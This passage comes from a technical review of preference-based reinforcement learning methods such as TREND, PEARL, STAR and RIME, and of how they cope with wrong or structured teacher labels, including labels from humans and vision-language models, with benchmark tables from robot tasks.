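Huang and colleagues tested TREND with a scripted teacher that gave wrong labels 20%, 30% or 40% of the time, with five runs each. At 40%, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on all three tasks. Even when PEBBLE and RIME received the same demonstrations, TREND's success rate was higher by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. If the demonstrations replaced RIME's exploration phase, as they do in TREND, RIME lost the intrinsic rewards that its warm start needs, which would make it a weaker baseline.

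An ablation on Button Press with 40% of labels wrong tested the two additions to PEBBLE separately and together. PEBBLE alone failed completely. Letting the three models select for one another raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE with the demonstration but without the selection avoided complete failure but did not perform well. Methods that use no demonstrations should be compared with the success rate of about 40%.

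The ablation doesn't show whether imitation is a better preparation than exploration, because the policy also keeps training on the demonstration throughout the second phase. A clearer test would use demonstrations in the first phase only. Huang and colleagues argue that imitation is much more effective on hard tasks, where seeking unfamiliar states rarely leads to anything useful. That is plausible for an arm that must grasp a hammer, but their experiments don't isolate this effect.

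Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they measure how selection affects the accuracy of the labels. On Hammer with 40% of the labels wrong, about 80% of the labels used for training were correct. If the models select 60% of all labels and 80% of those are correct, they keep four-fifths of the correct labels and three-tenths of the wrong ones. By the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², lowering the error rate from 40% to 20% reduces the number of labels needed about ninefold, which far outweighs losing 40% of the data. However, the remaining errors are not random, because they are the wrong labels to which the models assign the highest probability.

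Also on Hammer, letting each model select its own data beat PEBBLE but did worse than having the models exchange data. This supports the idea that part of the benefit comes from breaking the loop.

The 60% selection rate happens to match the share of correct labels when 40% are wrong. When only 20% are wrong, the same rate discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues found that, with 40% of labels wrong, TREND still worked fairly well at selection rates from 50% to 65%. They recommend matching the rate to the estimated share of correct labels. Like ADT, TREND therefore works best when the user has a rough idea of the teacher's error rate.

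### Rewards with a margin of uncertainty

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, let the reward model express doubt about its rewards. For each step it outputs a mean r̂ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a normal distribution. During training, the program draws sample rewards

r = r̂ + σ × z

where z is standard normal noise, and uses them in a second cross-entropy loss next to the usual one on the means. A contradictory label can then increase σ instead of only shifting the mean. Left alone, training would shrink σ to zero, since sampled rewards with a large spread predict the labels badly. A penalty on low entropy prevents this.

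PEARL works offline, from recorded behaviour, so a wrong reward cannot affect the experience it later learns from. When Liu and colleagues reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on three robot-arm tasks, modelling the uncertainty helped most at the higher error rates. They also tested it on labels transferred from one task to another by matching similar patterns of movement. On average, about 75% of these labels were correct. Across ten pairs of tasks, training on the transferred labels led to 71% success with an ordinary reward model and 78% with one that modelled uncertainty. The ordinary model reached 84% with correct labels, so modelling the uncertainty recovered roughly half of the success lost to wrong labels.

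### Limiting the model's confidence

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mainly targets overconfidence. It smooths the labels with a constant ε, so that the best-fitting difference between two reward sums is log((1 − ε)/ε) instead of infinity. With ε = 0.05, for example, the difference is 2.94. It also trains a second, conservative Q-network that is limited to actions already in the replay buffer, and penalises the policy for straying from the actions this network recommends. This limits the damage when the reward model overrates an action the agent has never tried.

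With 100 labels on Window Open, STAR reached 65% success. It reached 50% without the smoothing, 41% without the policy penalty and 10% without either. The penalty also made the values more accurate on Cheetah, where STAR overestimated them by 7%, compared with 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 32% for SURF.

The scripted teacher in these tests made no mistakes, so they show that STAR gets more out of few labels but don't test whether it withstands wrong ones. Smoothing alone failed in Cheng and colleagues' test at 30% errors. The formula suggests this is because random errors at rate ε already limit the best-fitting difference to log((1 − ε)/ε), as smoothing does. At 30% errors, the average label favours the better clip by 70 to 30, and smoothing with ε = 0.05 changes this only to 68 to 32. Smoothing can still discourage the model from memorising individual labels, and Bai and colleagues found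 that tasks with fewer labels benefited from more of it. Bai and colleagues' policy penalty may be more useful against wrong labels because it doesn't depend on identifying them, but this remains untested.

### Outliers, mixtures and teachers with a record

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat wrong labels as rare outliers. A method of this kind can give each label an adjustable offset δ, added to the difference in reward sums in favour of the teacher's choice, and add a penalty λ|δ| to the loss. For most labels, the loss is lowest when the offset is zero. For a label that strongly contradicts the model, the offset grows until the label's weight in training falls to λ. With λ = 0.3, a reversed label would weigh 0.3 instead of 0.95 if the model gave the opposite choice a probability of 0.95. The approach suits occasional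 errors better than a teacher who is wrong 40% of the time, because it assumes that few labels need an offset.

Mixing corrupted preferences (MCP) changes the training data instead. It creates additional examples from the existing comparisons to dilute the effect of wrong labels.

All these methods judge labels one at a time. When several teachers answer, the program can also judge the teachers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each teacher k a trust value αₖ and predict that teacher's preference as

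P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(S(A) − S(B))))

A positive α means that the teacher usually agrees with the learned reward, an α near zero means that the answers are random, and a negative α means that the teacher usually picks the worse clip. Suppose clip A's sum is 2 higher than clip B's and a teacher has α = −1. The predicted probability that this teacher chooses B is then 0.88. When the teacher does choose B, training slightly increases A's lead, whereas the ordinary loss would sharply reduce it.

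This form of reversal is safer than RIME's in one respect, because it depends on all of a teacher's labels rather than a single surprising one. But reversing every reward and every trust value at once leaves all predictions unchanged, so the right version cannot be determined from the labels alone. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every teacher, so that the majority of teachers determines which version the method learns. In synthetic tests where reliable teachers outnumbered hostile ones, the method learned the right version about 99% of the time. It also outperformed PEBBLE, RIME and MCP on four robot tasks. The method has no such advantage with only one teacher whose errors are random, because there are no other teachers to compare against.

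Disagreement between teachers can also reflect different standards instead of errors. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models side by side, and another network sets how much each one contributes to a given trajectory's score. A single model would have to average the conflicting answers. The paper reports more reliable predictions and policies than strong single-model methods on locomotion and robot-arm benchmarks. Unlike RIME, the method doesn't have to treat a label that contradicts one model as wrong, since another model may fit it.

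## Do these methods withstand the errors that people and models make?

Cheng et al. and Huang et al. developed their filters mainly on labels that programs had flipped at random. People and vision-language models can contradict the true reward at least as often as those programs did, and their errors are probably not random.

### How often people contradict the scripted reward

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips. They told the students only the goal. For each student, they ran RIME and PEBBLE at the same time and shuffled the clips from both, so the student could not tell which algorithm a pair came from. Each algorithm received 100 labels, ten per session.

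Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward that experts had written for this task. RIME still did significantly better than PEBBLE, and its agents learned to do several backflips in a row. The comparison is fair because it was blinded, but it covers only one task and five people.

RIME's success would be surprising if the students had erred at random. At a 40% error rate, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is 25, so 100 labels would carry about as much information as four correct ones, whereas Lee and colleagues used 50 of their own labels to teach the same behaviour. The students more likely judged the clear cases well and guessed on the rest. A teacher who knows the answer for one pair in five and guesses on the rest also has a 40% error rate, but supplies 20 reliable labels in every 100. Cheng and colleagues do not report which pairs the students got wrong. Haste may have contributed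 to the errors, since the labelling took about five minutes, or at most three seconds a pair.

Yang and colleagues measured even more disagreement in two existing sets of human labels for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that turns a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one set and 55% in the other, compared with the 50% expected from random labels.

### When disagreement is not an error

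A scripted reward is a poor standard if it leaves out something people care about. In PEBBLE's experiments, a two-legged walker earned the full benchmark reward while hopping on one leg. A person who correctly preferred clips of normal walking would often have disagreed with that reward.

People may also have judged the pen's movement by a sensible standard that differs from the reward. If 60% of the labels were wrong, a method that followed them would learn to prefer the worse clip. But FB-PbRL, the offline method of Yang and colleagues, scored 70 on the set with 60% disagreement and 89 on the other, and a competing method scored 76 and 75 on the same two sets.

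Another possibility is that the labels hardly mattered. Offline methods can do well with a bad reward if they stay close to recorded behaviour that is already good, and on these tasks FB-PbRL includes a term for imitating the recorded actions. Yang and colleagues themselves treat the disagreement as noise and think it limits their results. Training on reversed or random labels would help show whether the labels mattered, but they report such a test only for Quadruped.

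People also disagree with one another. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a shared reward tends to neglect minority preferences, while a separate reward for each user has too few labels to learn from. Their method, PREC, trains a small, fixed number of reward models, each for a group of users with similar tastes. Users label single clips as good or bad.

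PREC first trains a shared network, without labels, to predict how each action changes the state. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains that user's labels and retraining the reward models. Each model trains mostly on its own group's labels, but it also gives a small weight to other users' labels so that a small group's model does not overfit. In simulated locomotion tasks with few and noisy labels, Kim and colleagues report that PREC did better than one shared policy or one policy per user. A filter like RIME's could wrongly discard a minority's labels because they contradict the majority's reward.

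### Teachers with a consistent fault

B-Pref's Equal teacher labels close pairs as ties, its Skip teacher skips comparisons of poor clips, and its Myopic teacher bases its labels mostly on the end of each clip. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with all three over five runs. Each cell gives RIME's result, then PEBBLE's.

| Task | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 955 / 931 | 951 / 904 | 952 / 763 |
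| Quadruped | 784 / 743 | 756 / 776 | 688 / 623 |
| Button Press | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% |
| Hammer | 54% / 53% | 55% / 55% | 71% / 48% |

Only the Myopic teacher gives wrong labels. With that teacher, RIME leads PEBBLE by about 2.6 standard errors on Walker but by less than one on Hammer. Meta-Reward-Net, the third method in this test, has no filter, but it also scored well above PEBBLE on Walker with the Myopic teacher, reaching 882. RIME also beat PEBBLE on Walker with an error-free teacher, so its warm start may explain part of its lead.

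### Errors that depend on the clips

The Myopic teacher's mistakes depend on what happens in the two clips. Li and colleagues study this kind of error more generally and call it feature-dependent noise. Their function N(A, B) gives the probability that the label for clips A and B is reversed. Uniform noise is the special case in which N is the same for every pair. They tested the following kinds of feature-dependent noise.

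- **Similarity noise** affects pairs of similar segments. One version of N is min(1, 1/D²), where D is the distance between the two segments' states and actions. At a distance of 2, the teacher errs 25% of the time, and at 10 only 1%. "Distance" in the tables below means this direct measure. "VAE" means that a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, first reduces each segment to a shorter list of numbers (from 1,150 to 128 on Cheetah).
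- **Magnitude noise** affects pairs in which the robot uses much more motor force in one segment than in the other. The idea is that violent movement looks unstable and confuses the teacher.
- **Margin-dependent noise** affects the pairs on which the current reward model is least certain. The program ranks pairs by the gap between their predicted reward sums and reverses the labels of those with the smallest gaps.
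- **Hybrid noise** combines margin-dependent noise with one of the other kinds by ranking pairs on a weighted average of two scores.
- **Adversarial noise** affects pairs for which the wrong label would have the lowest divergence from the model's prediction. Choosing them requires knowing the right answers, so this is a stress test rather than a model of a teacher.

The formula for magnitude noise has a problem. Let Δ be the average force in A minus the average force in B. Li and colleagues give

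N(A, B) = σ(β log(1 + |Δ|) × sign(Δ))

where σ is the logistic function and β is 1. (The printed formula has "sin", but their text describes the sign.) For Δ = 1, the probability of an error is 0.67. If the same two clips appear in the opposite order, Δ is −1 and the probability is 0.33. The two orders always average 0.5, so the formula alone cannot produce an error rate of 10%. It also violates their assumption that the order of the clips does not matter. They say elsewhere that this noise reverses labels on pairs with large differences in force, so they may have ranked the pairs by the size of Δ.

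### RIME under feature-dependent noise

Li and colleagues ran RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped at error rates from 10% to 40%, five times per setting. They used 1,000 labels on Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 on Quadruped. The tables show average final returns.

| Walker | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Distance | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| VAE | 884 | 814 | 663 | 94 |
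| Magnitude | 905 | 723 | 625 | 271 |
| Margin | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 | 660 | 369 | 170 |
| VAE hybrid | 829 | 639 | 267 | 84 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 728 | 560 | 338 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 898 | 822 | 550 | 217 |

| Cheetah | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Distance | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| VAE | 601 | 532 | 369 | 212 |
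| Magnitude | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Distance hybrid | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| VAE hybrid | 569 | 410 | 433 | 251 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 522 | 497 | 403 | 79 |
| Adversarial | 565 | 531 | 408 | 26 |

| Quadruped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Distance | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |
| VAE | 402 | 317 | 230 | 130 |
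| Magnitude | 568 | 419 | 216 | 107 |
| Margin | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |
| Distance hybrid | 326 | 231 | 156 | 91 |
| VAE hybrid | 523 | 371 | 150 | 120 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 478 | 312 | 130 | 58 |
| Adversarial | 508 | 432 | 85 | 79 |

In 65 of the 96 comparisons, RIME's return is lower under non-uniform noise than under uniform noise at the same error rate. This happens in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. Many of these differences mean little because the standard deviations are often above 100, but some are too large to be due to chance. On Cheetah with 30% errors, the return is 473 under uniform noise and 182 under margin-dependent noise, a difference of 4.6 standard errors. With 40% errors, the agent reaches 309 under uniform noise but learns almost nothing under margin-dependent or distance hybrid noise.

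Only magnitude hybrid noise is worse than uniform noise in all 12 settings. But Li and colleagues tried several weights for its two scores and kept what they call the optimum for each task and error rate, presumably the one that hurt RIME most. The other hybrids used equal weights throughout. Magnitude hybrid noise also lowered PEBBLE's return in 11 of 12 settings, so it affects more than the filter.

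On the robot-arm tasks Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer, RIME did worse under feature-dependent noise than under uniform noise in about four-fifths of comparisons. On Button Press with 40% errors, the return was 1,238 under uniform noise and 68 under margin-dependent noise.

### Why errors near the decision boundary escape the filter

RIME's filter cannot separate correct labels from wrong ones when the model's prediction for a pair is uncertain. Suppose the model's reward sum for clip A, the better one, exceeds that for clip B by only 0.3. A correct label then has a loss of 0.55 and a reversed one 0.85, so both pass the threshold of 1.24 from the earlier example. If the sums differ by 4, a reversed label has a loss of 4.02 and RIME drops it. The filter can therefore remove some of the errors from uniform noise, which affects clear and uncertain pairs alike, whereas margin-dependent noise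 affects only the uncertain pairs.

Averaging over many labels helps against uniform noise but not against margin-dependent noise. At a 30% rate, margin-dependent noise reverses every label in the least certain 30% of pairs and none elsewhere, so the labels in that region are consistently wrong. After the model has learned from them, a later correct label on a similar pair may appear to be an error.

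Magnitude noise is often easier to handle for the same reason. Clips with very different motor forces usually differ in other ways too, so the model may clearly predict which one is preferred, which makes a reversed label easier to detect. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that RIME can recognise the pairs with large forces as noisy. On Button Press with 40% errors, where they based the noise on the movement of the robot's hand instead of motor force, RIME's return was 2,907, more than twice its return under uniform noise.

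On Walker, adversarial noise harms RIME less than uniform noise at every error rate, even though it should be the worst case. This may be because a wrong label that matches the model's existing prediction has little effect on training. It leaves the model's error uncorrected but does not make it much worse.

### When errors between similar segments are harmless

Ranking two nearly identical clips in the wrong order does little harm because their true rewards are usually close. The wrong label also changes the reward model less. For example, if a reward model multiplies forward distance by a single weight, a label changes that weight in proportion to the difference in distance between the clips. A wrong label therefore has one-fiftieth of the effect when the clips differ by 0.1 metres instead of 5.

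Li and colleagues give the first of these reasons for RIME's results under distance noise. On Walker with 40% errors, for example, its return was 360 under distance noise and 120 under uniform noise. Margin-dependent noise is different because the model can be uncertain about two behaviors that aren't similar. Early in training, it may give nearly equal scores to standing and lying down, and a wrong label on that pair badly misleads the agent.

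Similar clips can also have very different rewards. On Hammer with 10% errors, distance noise cut RIME's return from 4,058 to 1,378. A hand that has grasped the hammer and one that has just missed it are in nearly the same position, but only the first can drive in the screw. So errors on similar clips are probably harmless only if small differences between clips don't matter for the task.

Li and colleagues conclude that VAE noise is harder for RIME than distance noise, but their final returns do not clearly support this. Both types of noise were worse than uniform noise in 8 of 12 settings, and RIME's average returns on Walker and Quadruped were higher with VAE noise than with distance noise.

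### RIME against methods without a filter

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF under every kind of noise except adversarial noise. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Counting from their tables of final returns gives 81%, 50% and 28%. They do not explain the difference, which could arise if they judged whole learning curves.

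Failing to come first is a weak criticism of a method when four methods are compared, because each would fail to come first 75% of the time if all were equally good. Judged by final returns, RIME failed to come first more often than that only on Cheetah. Averaging the final returns over all seven kinds of feature-dependent noise and all four error rates is a fairer comparison.

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
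|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 535 | 452 | 479 | 267 |
| Cheetah | 394 | 440 | 457 | 241 |
| Quadruped | 267 | 173 | 165 | 171 |

RIME still leads on Walker and Quadruped, but on Cheetah, training without filtering would have worked better. RIME's weakness on Cheetah is specific to structured errors. Under uniform noise, it averaged 497 there, slightly above PEBBLE's 480. On Button Press, RIME's advantage shrinks. With 30% uniform noise, its return was 2,782 and PEBBLE's was 259. Under margin-dependent noise, the returns were 865 and 518, and PEBBLE was ahead at 40% errors.

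Li and colleagues found that RUNE was the most stable method on Cheetah. With 10% errors, its returns stayed between 606 and 673 across all kinds of noise, while RIME's ranged from 522 to 652. With 40% errors, RUNE's returns never fell below 119, while RIME's twice fell to nearly zero. RUNE's bonus for uncertain rewards may help by leading the agent to try behaviour that a wrong label has made look bad. This stability did not extend to Quadruped, where RUNE had the lowest average of the four methods. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found RUNE much weaker than PEBBLE on Cheetah under random errors, so its good results there need confirmation.

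A filter can do better if it is given information about the errors in advance. For similarity noise on Walker, Li and colleagues specified both the kind of noise and the error rate, and the program trained only on the least similar pairs. This consistently beat RIME. When they specified only the kind of noise, the program used the least similar half of the pairs, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Real users would rarely have such information, but a designer might reasonably guess that people confuse similar clips.

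### An unexplained difference on Walker

RIME performs much worse on Walker in Li and colleagues' experiments than in Cheng and colleagues', even under uniform noise. Both groups used 1,000 labels and five runs for the results below.

| Error rate | RIME, Cheng and colleagues | RIME, Li and colleagues | PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues | PEBBLE, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 894 | 633 | 656 | 563 |
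| 30% | 741 | 363 | 431 | 535 |

The gap for RIME is 3.4 standard errors at 20% errors and 3.8 at 30%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 40% errors, the returns were 498 and 120. The two groups' results for PEBBLE are much closer, which suggests that they used similar simulations and basic agents. The gap probably comes from RIME's own additions or their settings. It doesn't affect every task, since RIME scored 301 and 313 on Quadruped at 30% errors, and 247 and 309 on Cheetah at 40%.

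The settings that Li and colleagues list (the number of labels, the questions per session, the length of exploration and the learning rate) match the original. They do not list the filter's settings or say which scheme selected the questions. Either could matter. RIME is sensitive to how its threshold is set, and the return of 363 lies within the range that fixed thresholds gave on this task. The original return of 741 may also somewhat overstate RIME's performance, since Cheng and colleagues tuned it on Walker at this error rate.

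The low baseline makes structured errors look less harmful. At 30% errors on Walker, only two of the eight kinds of feature-dependent noise give a lower return than 363, but all eight give a lower return than 741. The Walker results are therefore weak evidence that RIME copes with structured errors. They also don't prove that all eight kinds are worse than uniform noise, because whatever lowered the uniform result probably lowered the others too. Running both groups' code with the same settings and random seeds could identify the cause of the low baseline.

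### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model can label thousands of image pairs, but it may misread the images. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model family from early 2025. They first had the model describe two images and how they differed with respect to the goal. In a second prompt, they gave it only this text and asked which image was better. They discarded pairs on which the model was unsure.

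In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and returns closer to zero are better. In Soccer, a Meta-world task, a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. The last column shows the result with uniform noise at the same error rate.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
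| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model's result on CartPole is the clearest sign that an error rate alone can mislead. With random errors at 45.8%, learning should take about 140 times as many labels as it would without errors, and the agent trained on such labels failed completely. The agent trained on the model's labels did far better. The model made most of its mistakes when comparing images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so the agent still learned from the labels that a large lean was bad.

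The larger models do not show the same advantage. Their labels led to worse returns on CartPole than uniform noise did, but Li and colleagues ran them with only one random seed. No agent solved Soccer, where the models also confused similar images. In one case, a model reported that the ball was out of view when it was in the goal. The task is to get the ball into the goal, so this mistake can do much more harm than confusing two pole angles.

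Huang and colleagues used Gemini-1.5-Flash, a 2024 model, to label pairs for three robot-arm tasks. On Drawer Open, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that doesn't filter its labels, succeeded about 20% of the time, and about 40% with one expert demonstration added. TREND, whose three reward models select labels for one another, succeeded about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that TREND can handle at least some of the errors a real model makes, although its demonstrations also help.

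On Hammer and Button Press, the error rate rose as high as 50%, and both TREND and RL-VLM-F performed poorly. Huang and colleagues blame the models' difficulty with simulated scenes, movement over time and camera angles. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may judge the same clips better.
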